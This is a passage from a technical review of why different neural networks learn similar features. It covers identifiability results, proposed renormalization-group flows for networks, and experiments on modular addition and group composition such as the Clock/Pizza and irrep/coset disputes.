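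Ziyin and Chuang prove the general result for networks of any depth and sufficient width, with inputs that differ by any invertible matrix. All hidden layers have the same inner products up to a constant factor, so they differ only by rotation and scale. This match is stronger than the linear maps of identifiability theory, but it doesn't pair up individual neurons. The shared representation also depends on the training targets. In the example, multiplying the second target by 4 would stretch the hidden layer by 4 in that direction. The alignment fails with weight decay, with noise-free training, or when each network's data contain information that the other's lack.

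They argue that this mechanism matches none of the three causes that Huh and colleagues proposed, since all the solutions compute the same function and are therefore equally simple as functions. One could still call a preference for small gradients a simplicity bias on the weights. The larger problem is that the theorem also aligns every layer with every other layer of the same network. That fits a deep linear network, whose middle layers do little except rotate their input, but not an image classifier, whose layers build car detectors out of wheel detectors. The theorem shows that training noise can select a common representation, but not that it does so in networks of practical interest.

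There is some evidence against complete selection in nonlinear networks. *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026) describes pairs of networks that received the same further training after different training histories. In 16 of 20 pairs, accuracy matched within 10,000 updates. At that point the representations still differed measurably, and the networks gave different answers on about 3% of examples. Training history therefore still had an effect on this timescale, though longer training might have removed it.

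### From subspaces to single features

Most of the theorems so far leave at least a rotation undetermined. Nelson and colleagues try to remove this ambiguity. They first extend identifiability to middle layers. If two networks have the same outputs, and their later layers change distances by a factor of at most 1 + L, the middle layers match, up to a rotation, with an error proportional to √(2L + L²). Reducing L from 10% to 1% reduces this error by only about two thirds. L is also hard to measure in real networks.

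They then apply independent component analysis, which looks for directions along which the activations vary independently. If the representation has such directions and is not Gaussian, these directions fix the rotation, leaving only the order and signs of the components undetermined. The table gives the average mismatch between two training runs of the same model, as a fraction of the representation's diameter. Pythia-160M is a small language model and ResNet-18 is an image classifier.

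| Model | Reordering the neurons | Independent components | Best rotation | Best linear map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 0.219 | 0.202 | 0.150 | 0.131 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.382 | 0.312 | 0.206 | 0.175 |

Matching individual neurons between runs works worst, as the theory predicts. Independent components close 25% of the gap between reordering and rotation in the language model and 40% in the image classifier, so they are a better guide to shared features than neurons. But much of the agreement between runs still can't be traced to individual directions.

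In *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) make the stronger proposal that every object has a short list of attributes, which depends only on the object. Each model represents these attributes along its own directions and with its own strengths, plus some noise. Two good models should then agree on which objects are close neighbours, because such objects share many attributes, but the models may disagree on larger distances. When the researchers applied sparse autoencoders to a range of models, the resulting lists of active features were often more alike across images and text than the original representations were.

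They also found that language models agree more on common words than on rare ones. The disagreement shrinks roughly as one over the square root of a word's frequency, the same rate as sampling error, which supports the view that the models are estimating something in the data. The evidence for a shared list of attributes is weaker. Bangachev and colleagues assume the list instead of deriving it from training, and they test it by comparing similarities between inputs, which can agree even if individual features do not match one to one.

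## Attempts to find a renormalization flow in neural networks

If networks learn similar features because they model similar data, then different data should give different features. An explanation like the one in physics would have to establish the stronger claim that networks with different data and designs learn similar features because most of those differences are irrelevant in the renormalization group's sense. Researchers have proposed several renormalization flows for neural networks, but so far these concern the data, learning curves or statistics of the weights, and none has been shown to make features universal.

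### What a flow would need

The table compares what physicists have for the Ising model with what they would need for networks.

| Ingredient | Ising model | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|
| Space of descriptions | All couplings that the symmetry allows | No agreed choice |
| Scale | Distance on the lattice | Several candidates |
| Coarse-graining map | Blocking, then rescaling | Several proposals, often without rescaling |
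| Fixed point | The critical fixed point | Known for some very wide networks |
| Relevant directions | Temperature and external field | Unknown, and possibly many |

One difficulty is choosing a space of descriptions for the flow to act on. Networks of different sizes have different numbers of weights, so they aren't points in the same weight space. One could instead describe each network by the function it computes, but this leaves out the features. The "difference" and "counting" networks described earlier have different hidden features but would be the same point in a space of functions. A flow that explained shared features would need descriptions that include what happens inside the network.

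Scale is also hard to define in a neural network. Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, propose building interpretability tools on renormalization and discuss several candidates for scale. In a diffusion model, which generates an image by removing noise in steps, the scale could be the noise level, since the overall composition appears before the fine texture. In a language model, it could be the length of text over which something stays constant, which is long for the topic and short for grammar. They don't count width or training set size as scales, because these only select which regime a network is in. They also note that physicists rescale by changing units of measurement, but everything in a network is dimensionless, so rescaling would need another principle, which nobody has found yet.

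Greenspan and colleagues expect that coarse-graining a network without limit would eventually leave only noise, so they would stop at the scale where one measures the behaviour of interest. Whether a feature is relevant then depends on the behaviour, so the same feature might matter for translation and be negligible for arithmetic. This notion of relevance could still be useful for auditing, if one could prove that the discarded features change the behaviour by at most a small amount. But it's weaker than universality in physics, where the fixed point determines which deviations are relevant.

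### Boltzmann machines and block spins

The best-known attempt uses restricted Boltzmann machines, an older kind of network made of spins. Visible spins v hold the data, such as the black and white pixels of an image, and are coupled to hidden spins h. The machine gives each arrangement of spins a probability proportional to exp(−E(v, h)), where E is the energy, and training adjusts the couplings until the visible spins have nearly the same distribution as the data. The hidden spins can then serve as data for another machine, and repeating this builds a stack.

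Mehta and Schwab (2014), in *An exact mapping between the Variational Renormalization Group and Deep Learning*, compared this with a version of blocking that Kadanoff had developed in the 1970s. Kadanoff coupled the original spins to block spins through an adjustable function T and then summed over the original spins. If H(v) is the energy function of the original spins, the block spins have the energy function H′ given by

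exp(−H′(h)) = Σ_v exp(T(v, h) − H(v))

The step is exact if Σ_h exp(T(v, h)) = 1 for every v. In that case exp(T) is the probability of each block arrangement given the original one, so T is simply a blocking rule. To connect this with a Boltzmann machine, Mehta and Schwab set

T(v, h) = H(v) − E(v, h)

The two H terms cancel in the sum, leaving Σ_v exp(−E(v, h)), which is proportional to the distribution of the machine's hidden spins. The step is exact when the machine reproduces the data perfectly. For an imperfect machine the two differ, because Kadanoff's method minimises an error in the free energy, while training minimises the KL divergence.

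One of Mehta and Schwab's two examples is a one-dimensional chain of spins. In each round they summed out every other spin, which weakens the coupling J, as described earlier. Starting from J = 1, the coupling falls to 0.66, 0.35, 0.11 and 0.01 in four rounds. They constructed by hand a stack of hidden layers with these couplings, which carries out the same steps.

Mehta and Schwab trained a stack of restricted Boltzmann machines, with layers of 1,600, 400, 100 and 25 spins, on simulated samples of the two-dimensional Ising model from slightly above the critical temperature. Each hidden spin came to depend on a compact block of the lattice, and the blocks grew from layer to layer, as in Kadanoff's picture. The 25 spins in the last layer were enough to reconstruct the large-scale pattern of a sample. The design did not specify which spins were neighbours, so the blocks resulted from training.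 However, the training also penalised large weights, with a strength chosen to prevent every hidden spin from connecting to every visible one. Given that penalty, grouping strongly correlated neighbours is an obvious way to compress the data, whether or not the network is renormalizing.

Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick (2016), in *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?*, objected to the comparison. In their definition, renormalization requires a coarse-graining map that can be applied repeatedly and an energy function that keeps its form while its parameters change. They see renormalization as a special case of distilling the information relevant to a chosen quantity, usually large-scale behaviour, and therefore as having little to do with unsupervised learning, where the data have no labels and nobody has specified what to predict. They also offered a counterexample to the mapping. Schwab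 and Mehta (2016), in *Comment on "Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?"*, replied that the objection rests on a misunderstanding of Kadanoff's procedure and that the counterexample is consistent with the mapping.

The mapping is sound, since it follows from a line of algebra, but it also holds for machines that do no useful coarse-graining. One example is a machine with energy E(v, h) = H(v) + G(h), where the probabilities exp(−G(h)) add up to one. It reproduces the data perfectly and satisfies Kadanoff's condition for an exact step, yet its hidden spins are independent of the visible ones. This machine needs couplings among the visible spins, which a restricted machine lacks, but Mehta and Schwab note that their correspondence holds for any Boltzmann machine. Whether a trained network keeps the large-scale information therefore depends on its training, not on the mapping, and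 the objection seems right on this point.

Even a perfect version of this scheme wouldn't explain why different networks learn the same features. Its flow runs through the layers of one network and changes the distribution of the data, whereas an explanation would need a flow that makes different networks converge. Each layer also learns its own T, so the stack doesn't apply one map repeatedly, and Mehta and Schwab didn't extract a fixed point or a critical exponent from the trained layers.

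### A fixed point for learning curves

Peraza Coppola, Helias and Ringel (2025), in *Renormalization group for deep neural networks*, come closer to this, because their flow acts on distributions over trained networks. They study very wide networks trained with added noise until the distribution of weights stops changing. In the limit of infinite width, the trained network's output is a Gaussian process, and one can write it as a sum of fixed patterns, or modes, numbered from k = 1. The modes come from the kernel K described earlier. The kernel gives mode k a strength λ_k, and the function to be learned contains it with amplitude y_k. Both typically follow power laws:

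λ_k ∝ k^(−p) and y_k² ∝ k^(−q)

With P training examples and a noise level κ, the network on average learns a fraction

λ_k / (λ_k + κ/P)

of mode k. With p = 1.2, κ = 1 and P = 1,000, it learns 98% of mode 10, half of mode 316 and under 2% of mode 10,000. More data moves the boundary between learned and unlearned modes to higher k.

The modes provide a notion of scale, with high k corresponding to fine detail. Each step of the flow integrates out the highest modes and then rescales k to restore its original range. Peraza Coppola and colleagues add a coupling U that makes the theory slightly non-Gaussian. U can represent the effects of finite width or a change in the loss, so networks that differ in these ways start from different values of U.

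In the case for which they first derive the flow, U grows as modes are removed, so it's relevant. In a magnet, by contrast, microscopic details fade towards the large-scale end of the flow. The networks instead become alike because, with more data, the boundary of what the network can learn lies closer to the highest modes, so fewer rounds of removal are needed to reach it and U grows less. Two networks with different values of U therefore behave more and more like the same Gaussian process as P increases. The fixed point for these networks is at the fine-detail end of the flow.

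This gives a universal law for learning curves, which show how the loss falls as the amount of data P increases. In the Gaussian theory, the error of the average network falls as P^(−(q−1)/p), and the part due to variation between networks falls as P^(−(p−1)/p). With p = 1.2 and q = 1.3, the exponents are −0.25 and −0.17. The slowest correction from U falls as P^(−0.33), so it shrinks as P^(−0.17) relative to the slowest part of the loss. A thousand times more data would reduce its relative size only by a factor of about three. Peraza Coppola and colleagues therefore warn that networks trained on realistic amounts of data may be far from the Gaussian law.

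They also tested their flow's predictions. They simulated learning from 1,000 examples and used the flow to calculate which settings should give the same error on each mode with only 500. The errors matched on the modes the two simulations shared, but were larger when they cut the data without adjusting the settings. A renormalization group should be able to make this kind of prediction, and none of the other attempts here has a comparable test.

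However, the theory is limited in scope. It assumes strong regularization, which keeps the network from fitting its training data closely, and it doesn't distinguish training error from test error. Its flow equations depend explicitly on how many modes have already been removed, so they have no counterpart of the Wilson–Fisher fixed point, the non-Gaussian fixed point that determines the critical exponents of three-dimensional magnets. Even the growth rate of U is a range instead of a single number.

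The larger difficulty for explaining learned features is that the theory's fixed point is a Gaussian process, the limit in which a wide network's hidden features hardly change during training. The network's design and the data set the modes before training starts, so two networks could follow the same learning curve without learning any of the same features. The theory's universality is currently strongest near this limit, but Peraza Coppola and colleagues point to earlier work in which departures from the limit capture some feature learning, so an extended theory might explain more.

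### The spectra of trained layers

Martin (2026), in *A Spectral Renormalization-Group View of Learning*, looks for universality in the weights of trained networks. If a layer's weight matrix W has N rows, the eigenvalues λ of WᵀW/N measure how strongly the layer amplifies different directions of its input. In well-trained layers, the density of large eigenvalues often falls off roughly as λ^(−a). Martin reports that a is often near 2 in the best layers, based on scans of hundreds of models.

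Under this proposal, a = 2 marks a fixed point. If the eigenvalues are grouped into bands such as 1 to 2, 2 to 4 and 4 to 8, their sum within a band changes by a factor of 2^(2−a) from one band to the next. If a = 2.5, each band contributes 0.71 times as much as the one before, and if a = 1.5 it contributes 1.41 times as much. At a = 2 all the bands contribute equally, which is the marginal case. Martin suggests that when a is below 2, a few directions dominate the layer and the network overfits, fitting accidents of its training data.

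The calculation is correct, but it compares bands within one trained layer. It doesn't show that training moves layers towards a = 2, and Martin acknowledges that it doesn't prove a fixed point exists. Evidence for either has to come from measurements.

Some of the measurements fit the proposal only partly. Martin trained small networks on MNIST with six learning rates and five seeds each. At the highest learning rate, the average exponent of the first layer was 2.004, close to the proposed value of 2. But the contributions of four bands in the tail of the spectrum, relative to their average, were 0.79, 0.64, 0.76 and 1.80. At an exact fixed point they would all be 1. The excess in the top band might be an effect of the small matrices, but a fitted exponent of 2 doesn't guarantee a balanced spectrum.

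Changing the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates, also changed the exponents. With the common optimizer AdamW, the first layer's exponent quickly fell below 2 and stayed there. With Muon, a newer optimizer, the exponents of the first two layers were still near 4 after 20 passes through the data, although the two networks had reached similar accuracy. Over 500 passes, Muon's exponents fell slowly towards 2. The optimizers may approach one fixed point at different speeds, although AdamW's first layer had already gone past it. The comparison is also imperfect because Martin used different fitting options for the two optimizers in the first layer.

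Martin also tested a method that reshapes each layer's spectrum towards a = 2 during training. The exponents moved closer to 2, but test accuracy stayed about the same or fell slightly. In preliminary experiments, the method restored accuracy in a badly overfitted network. The exponent may therefore be useful for diagnosing overfitting, but it is poor evidence of a natural fixed point if training has to be pushed towards it.

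The claim that different architectures, data sets and optimizers lead to a common fixed point is a conjecture. Martin extends it to boosted trees, which make predictions by adding up many small decision trees. Boosted trees have no weight matrices, so one would first have to define a suitable spectrum. Martin says the evidence doesn't establish universality across all such learners.

A proof of the conjecture still wouldn't show that networks share features, because features are directions and eigenvalues don't determine directions. One layer could amplify dog ears by a factor of three and car wheels by a factor of one, and another could do the opposite, yet both would have the same spectrum. In a related point about training, Martin notes that rotating a layer's directions leaves its spectrum unchanged but generally changes what the whole network computes.

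### Fixed points against shared data

There may be no fixed point for features to flow to. Greenspan and colleagues write that there is "no fundamental reason" why the space of possible networks must have this structure. They add that even a coarse description of a network may need many features, which would rule out a short list of relevant directions. They have little reason to play down universality, since their proposal for interpretability doesn't depend on it.

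The fixed-point and shared-data explanations can be hard to tell apart because both predict that networks trained on the same data will often agree. Their predictions differ more when something changes.

| Change | If features come from a fixed point | If features come from shared data |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Most changes have no lasting effect, but a few relevant ones move networks to another class | Features change along with the statistics they depend on |
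| Architecture | Differences fade with scale, at rates that the fixed point determines | Networks keep the same useful information, but may represent it differently |
| Width | If narrowness is an irrelevant deviation, mismatch shrinks as a power of width, with the same exponent across a class | Agreement may grow as capacity grows, with no particular exponent |

Greater agreement between wider networks is therefore weak evidence for either theory. A common exponent would be much stronger evidence for a fixed point, particularly if someone had calculated it in advance. The two theories' predictions differ most clearly in the data row. If a statistic of the training data changed gradually, a shared-data theory would predict a gradual change in the features that use it. A fixed-point theory would predict that changing most statistics has almost no effect, while changing a few makes the network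 switch to a different set of features.

The few existing results mostly favour shared data as the explanation for universality. The circle of months survived the deletion of every co-occurrence between months because seasonal words made up for the deleted data. Number words did not, and a theory based on the data predicts this difference. A fixed-point theory would have to explain why seasonal words are relevant and number words aren't, which no existing flow can do.

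Evidence on architecture is mixed. The curve detectors shared by four image classifiers fit both explanations, because all four were trained on photographs. The two models of computer code had circuits for the same concepts, but in different layers. A fixed-point theory could treat the placement of circuits as non-universal, like a critical temperature, but its proponents would need to say so beforehand.

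Learning curves are closer to the pattern in physics. In the theory of Peraza Coppola and colleagues, finite width and small changes to the loss affect only corrections that fade as the data grow, while the exponents p and q remain important at any amount of data. They also cite earlier experiments in which the power laws for loss were robust to changes in architecture and training method. A fixed-point explanation may be right for how fast networks learn, even if it is wrong or unnecessary for what they learn.

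The test for features can't yet be run properly because only one side makes definite predictions. Designing it requires a renormalization flow that shows which differences between data sets are irrelevant to which features. Without such a flow, someone defending the fixed-point view could call any statistic relevant after seeing that it mattered.

### Data statistics in the role of symmetry and dimension

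The two explanations could both be right. In physics, symmetry and dimension determine the universality class, and the flow explains why little else matters. In networks, the statistics of the data could determine the class, and a flow could explain why data sets that differ in other ways lead to the same features.

Symmetry and locality reduce how much a network has to learn. Lin and colleagues give the example of a sound recording with n air pressures, whose energy function has only terms up to second order. For n = 1,000, a general function of this form has 501,501 coefficients. If each pressure interacts only with its neighbours, about 2,000 remain. If the statistics are also the same at every moment, there are 3. Similar restrictions limit the couplings that a physicist has to consider for a magnet. Photographs also have approximately local and uniform statistics, which helps to explain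 why small edge detectors are useful everywhere in an image.

The circle of months is an even closer parallel to universality in physics. Symmetry determines its waves, and the exact co-occurrence counts affect only their sizes, much as physical systems in the same universality class share exponents but differ in amplitudes. But the result follows directly from the symmetry and does not involve a renormalization flow or a fixed point.

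In the learning-curve theory, Peraza Coppola and colleagues say, the spectrum of the data takes the place of spatial dimension. In an ordinary field in d dimensions, the number of waves with wavenumber below s grows as s^d, and in the simplest theory the energy of a wave with wavenumber s grows as s². If the waves are ordered by increasing energy, the energy of the k-th wave therefore grows as k^(2/d). The corresponding quantity in the network theory is 1/λ_k, which grows as k^p, so p corresponds to 2/d. A spectrum with p = 2 is like a one-dimensional field, and one with p = 1.2 is like a field in about 1.7 dimensions.

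The comparison covers only the Gaussian part of the theory, because the coupling U links modes differently from ordinary local interactions. Also, real materials come in a few whole-number dimensions, whereas p can vary continuously and depends on both the network's architecture and the data. Classes defined by p would be more like the eight-vertex model's line of fixed points than the few classes of ordinary magnets, and there might be almost as many classes as data sets.

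Mehta and Schwab saw a possible obstacle: physicists usually apply renormalization to systems with many symmetries, while much of the data in deep learning has limited structure. Lin and colleagues note that even data from a simple Ising model can become complicated if one discards some of the spins or observes only arbitrary functions of them.

A description based on the spectrum leaves out the image statistics that lead to edge filters. Images of Gaussian noise can have the same correlations between pixels as photographs, and a kernel that depends only on those correlations would give the same p for both. But the noise contains no edges, so nothing in it would lead a sparse code to favor the small striped filters that it learns from photographs. Any universality classes for features would therefore have to depend on the statistics that distinguish edges from noise, as well as on p.

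## Controlled experiments on small networks

These theories are hard to test on photographs or text because nobody can list all the ways a network might do the task. Researchers have therefore trained small networks on arithmetic, where they know the task completely and can often work out the algorithm from the weights. They can then check whether networks with different random seeds or designs use the same algorithm. Even here, teams who studied nearly identical networks have disagreed about the answer.

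### Modular addition

The most studied task is addition modulo n, which means adding a and b and keeping the remainder after division by n. On a 12-hour clock, for example, three hours after 10 is 1. The network receives a and b as arbitrary symbols that don't indicate which numbers are neighbours, and has to pick the answer c from n candidates. Researchers train it on some of the n² pairs and test it on the rest.

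Networks that learn the task usually represent numbers with waves. For a frequency k, the features of a are cos(2πka/n) and sin(2πka/n), the coordinates of a point on a circle. These are Fourier features, named after the method of writing a signal as a sum of waves. The network combines the features of a and b and gives each candidate c roughly the score

Σ_k cos(2πk(a + b − c)/n)

where the sum runs over a few frequencies. Every term equals 1 at the right answer, while at wrong answers the terms partly cancel. The table gives the scores for 5 + 4 modulo 7, where the answer is 2.

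| Candidate c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| k = 1 and 2 | −1.12 | 0.40 | 2 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 |
| k = 1 and 3 | 0.40 | −0.28 | 2 | −0.28 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −1.12 |
| k = 1, 2 and 3 | −0.50 | −0.50 | 3 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

One frequency is enough to get the right answer, but only by a margin of 0.38. Any two frequencies raise the margin to 1.60.

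Nothing in the task favours one frequency over another. If we double every number modulo 7, all the sums remain correct, but frequency 1 turns into frequency 2, 2 into 3, and 3 into 1. Similar relabellings exist for every prime modulus, so the frequencies a network learns can depend only on its starting weights and on which pairs are in the training set. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) analyses a simplified network in which each neuron starts with a mixture of frequencies, and proves that the neuron's starting weights determine which frequency comes to dominate.

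### Group composition

Modular addition is a special case of group composition. A group is a set of operations that one can carry out in succession and undo, such as S5, the 120 ways of rearranging five items. Given two operations a and b, the network's task is to predict the single operation ab that has the same effect as b followed by a.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed one algorithm for all finite groups. It uses irreducible representations, or irreps, an algebraic term unrelated to a network's representation of its inputs. An irrep assigns a matrix ρ(a) to each element a, so that ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab), and cannot be split into smaller irreps. The algorithm has three steps:

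- Look up the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b).
- Multiply them to get ρ(ab).
- Score each candidate c by the trace of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹), the sum of the entries on its diagonal.

The trace is largest when the product is the identity matrix, which happens when c = ab. In modular addition the matrices are rotations, and the trace is 2cos(2πk(a + b − c)/n), the same score as before apart from a factor of 2. Neel Nanda and colleagues had already found the rotation version in a network trained on addition modulo 113.

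Chughtai and colleagues trained networks on seven groups: two cases of modular addition, the symmetries of two regular polygons, and three groups of permutations. For each group, they trained four networks with one hidden layer and four transformers, all from different random seeds, for a total of 56 networks. They also compared 50 seeds on S5, the group of permutations of five objects. In the S5 network they studied most closely, the traces of two irreducible representations accounted for 84.8% of the variance in the output scores. Replacing the scores with this approximation reduced the test loss by 70%, so the rest of the variance was apparently noise.

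They concluded that every network used the algorithm, but the irreps varied. On S5, most networks learned the sign irrep, which records whether a permutation is even or odd, and the standard irrep, which uses 4 × 4 matrices. Some networks learned other irreps or more of them, and no network learned the 6 × 6 irrep. Transformers used fewer irreps than the simpler networks despite having more parameters. Networks consistently learned the sign irrep first, but the order of the others varied and did not strictly follow their size.

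Chughtai and colleagues called this evidence for weak universality, meaning that networks share principles but implement them in somewhat arbitrary features. In the terms used here, it is a fairly strong form of partial universality, because the features all come from a short, known list. The researchers suggested that real tasks might have a similar "periodic table" of features, even if each network contains only some of them.

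### The dispute over the algorithm

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the experiment with 128 networks on S5 and 100 on S6, the permutations of six items. They found no evidence that the networks multiply matrices, except for the sign irrep, whose matrices are single numbers. In their account, neurons instead check facts such as whether ab moves the item in position 5 to position 1. Suppose that b moves this item to position i, and that a moves whatever is in position j to position 1. The fact is then true exactly when i = j. A neuron can test this by adding two numbers:

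| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number if i is this position | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Number if j is this position | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |

The sum is zero only when i = j. The neuron outputs zero for negative sums as well as for a match, but another neuron with the signs reversed outputs a positive value for those sums. For five items there are 25 facts of this type, and together they identify the permutation. The permutations that share such a fact form a coset. In over 99% of the neurons, the incoming values varied less within cosets of some kind than overall, and in most neurons they were nearly constant within each coset.

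The two accounts are hard to separate because they can produce identical scores. For the standard irrep, the trace of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹) is one less than the number of items that ab and c send to the same position, so a network that counts matching positions ranks the candidates exactly as one that multiplies matrices does. Stander and colleagues tested the network's internals by replacing each neuron's activation function with the absolute value, which is zero only when the neuron's summed input is zero. Accuracy stayed at 100% and the loss fell, as their account predicts, whereas the matrix account gives no reason to expect this.

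Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found structure that both teams had missed. The matrices of the standard irrep permute five evenly spaced vectors in four-dimensional space, just as the elements of S5 permute five items. The neurons use sets of vectors like this one, which gives them both the irrep property and the coset property. These sets also explain why networks learned the standard irrep more often than S5's other irrep with 4 × 4 matrices, which had puzzled Chughtai and colleagues. The other irrep's smallest set has ten vectors instead of five, and a complete circuit needs a neuron for every pair of vectors, so it takes at least 100 neurons instead of 25.

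Wu and colleagues tested each explanation by turning it into a program that calculates a guaranteed minimum accuracy without trying every input. With their own explanation, the guaranteed minimum was at least 95% for 45 of 100 S5 networks. The coset explanation gave no guarantee for any network, although they acknowledge that their translation of it may have been too pessimistic. They also repeated the earlier interventions on a network known not to fit the coset explanation, and the results again supported that explanation, so those interventions are weaker evidence for it than they seemed.

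The result only partly restores universality. All 100 networks had neurons with the irrep and coset properties, but Wu and colleagues claim to understand the complete circuit in only about half of them. Many of the others lacked some of the proposed structure, such as neurons for certain pairs of vectors.

### Predicting the irreps

Other researchers have tried to predict which irreps a network will learn. He, Wang and colleagues prove in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) that each neuron of a two-layer network almost surely settles on one irrep. *Sequential Group Composition* (2026) shows analytically that a similar network learns irreps one at a time, in an order that depends on how the inputs are encoded. The order may therefore be less arbitrary than it appeared in 2023.

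Jeong, Kim and Hwang (2026), in *Grokking as a Subspace Search*, used the multiplication table of S5 to calculate which subspace of the input space a trained network should use. They required the subspace to respect the symmetry of the task, to distinguish every element and to be as small as possible. Two subspaces met these requirements, one for each irreducible representation with 4 × 4 matrices, and each had 16 of the 120 dimensions.

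They tested this on grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples quickly but gets the test examples right only much later. Their ordinary networks took a median of 390 steps to memorise and 64,050 to generalise. When they confined a network to the calculated subspace, it generalised in 150 steps. A network confined to a random subspace of the same size could not fit its training examples.

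All 20 ordinary networks favoured the same candidate, but a small increase in the other candidate's share of the starting weights, from about 13% to 18%, made all five networks favour that one instead. Jeong and colleagues do not know why one candidate normally wins, though the neuron counts of Wu and colleagues suggest a reason. The agreement was also incomplete, as the median network had 90% of its input weights in the predicted subspace but eight of the 20 had only 33% to 57%.

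Of these experiments, this one comes closest to the predictions in physics, because the researchers calculated the shared features before training and then found them. However, the calculation depends on knowing the task's exact symmetry, and Jeong and colleagues say that the subspace is undefined for tasks without algebraic structure.

### Clocks and pizzas

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, went back to modular addition, with n = 59, and reported two algorithms where others had seen one. A transformer uses attention to decide, from its input, how much information to take from each position. This lets it multiply features of a by features of b, and so to add the two angles with identities such as

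cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

Zhong and colleagues call this the Clock algorithm. They then trained transformers whose attention was constant, so that it could only add the two points on the circle. The midpoint of two points lies in the direction of their average angle or directly opposite, and the neurons can double that angle by using absolute values, since |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. This is the Pizza algorithm, which gives the score

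Σ_k |cos(πk(a − b)/n)| cos(2πk(a + b − c)/n)

The extra factor makes the network's confidence lower for some pairs than for others with the same sum. Modulo 7, both 5 + 4 and 6 + 3 equal 2. With k = 1, the factor is 0.90 for 5 + 4 and 0.22 for 6 + 3. With k = 2, it is 0.62 for 5 + 4 and 0.90 for 6 + 3, so a second frequency helps with pairs for which the first gives a small factor.

In a network with constant attention, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the scores from a single circle, while the Clock formula explained 75%. Zhong and colleagues also measured how little the right answer's score depends on a − b, on a scale from 0 to 1, with higher values meaning less dependence. The value was 0.17 for that network and 0.85 for one with ordinary attention. When they mixed the two kinds of attention, the networks switched fairly sharply from Pizza to Clock as the share of ordinary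 attention rose, and wider networks switched at a higher share.

Zhong and colleagues also found that only 34% of the one-layer transformers that solved the task, and 6% to 12% of deeper ones, had circular embeddings by their criterion. An embedding is the vector a network learns for each input symbol. The other networks arranged the numbers in lines or more complicated curves, and the researchers left most of these unexplained.

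### The case for a single algorithm

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that Clock and Pizza implement the same algorithm, just as two programs can carry out the same search with different data structures. They compare the algorithm to the Chinese remainder theorem. For example, a number from 0 to 5 is determined by its remainders after division by 2 and by 3. If the remainders are 1 and 2, the number is 5. In the networks, the neurons of each frequency narrow the answer down to a set of similar values, and several frequencies together leave only one. This works even when the modulus n is prime and has no smaller factors to divide by.

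The theory predicts that the number of frequencies needs to grow only as the logarithm of n, and the networks that McCracken and colleagues trained followed this closely. According to their theorem, ten random frequencies are enough for n = 59 to give at least a 50% chance that every wrong answer scores less than half as much as the right one. Squaring n to 3,481 raises the number of frequencies only to 20.

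Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, make a more specific claim, that the Clock and Pizza designs produce activations with the same shape. They assume that each neuron in the first layer after attention receives

cos(2πka/n + φ) + cos(2πkb/n + φ′)

where the phases φ and φ′ follow the same distribution and vary continuously across neurons. If φ = φ′ in every neuron, all the neurons with frequency k receive weighted sums of the same two numbers:

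cos(2πka/n) + cos(2πkb/n) and sin(2πka/n) + sin(2πkb/n)

These are twice the coordinates of the Pizza midpoint, and they fill a disc. If the phases are independent, the neurons receive weighted sums of four numbers, and the shape is a torus, the surface of a ring. In both cases, the first layer does not form the circle that the Clock algorithm requires.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues examined one Clock and one Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published. In both, two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variance among the neurons of one frequency, as expected for a disc. They then trained networks with one hidden layer in four designs, 703 in total according to their main text but 703 of each design according to their appendix. For every neuron, they recorded the pair (a, b) that activated it most. In both attention designs, these pairs lay mostly near a = b, as expected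 if the phases are equal. The distance between the two designs' distributions was about 0.02, while each was about 0.1 from the distribution for a network that adds the embeddings without attention. Even the smallest of these differences was statistically significant.

They also counted the holes in the shape formed by the activations for networks with one to three layers, using 100 seeds for each model. The first layer usually formed a disc in both attention designs. It formed a torus in networks that receive the two embeddings side by side instead of added together.

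This is good evidence that the first layers of these networks do not use the Clock algorithm, but part of the original distinction remains. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found that activations in the Clock design also depend on a − b, which Zhong and colleagues had treated as the distinguishing feature of Pizza. But Zhong and colleagues had also measured a large difference in how strongly the scores depend on a − b, and networks with the same first-layer shape can still differ in later steps. The new networks also had more neurons and different training settings, which matters because small changes in settings had produced different algorithms in 2023.

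### Levels of description

Much of this dispute is about what must match for two networks to count as the same. The table compares a Clock network with a Pizza network at several levels.

| What one compares | Do they match? |
|---|---|
| Answers | Yes, if both solve the task |
| Abstract algorithm | Yes, according to McCracken and colleagues |
| Shape of first-layer activations | Yes, if the conditions on the phases hold |
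| How strongly scores depend on a − b | No, in the measurements of Zhong and colleagues |
| Frequencies | Often not, even between two seeds of one design |

The disagreement over S5 has the same structure, since the networks shared the properties of single neurons but not complete circuits. This pattern also appears outside algebra. *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019) compared recurrent networks, which process a sequence by repeatedly updating an internal state. The geometry of their activations varied considerably with the design, but the arrangement of the states that the updates leave unchanged varied much less. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* similarly predicts that activations from different networks should look alike after a suitable rotation, but that their weights should not. Its data from small networks and the language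 model Pythia-70m fit this prediction.

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) defines "the same algorithm" relative to a chosen level of abstraction, because it shows that trying to define it without choosing a level leads to pathological definitions.

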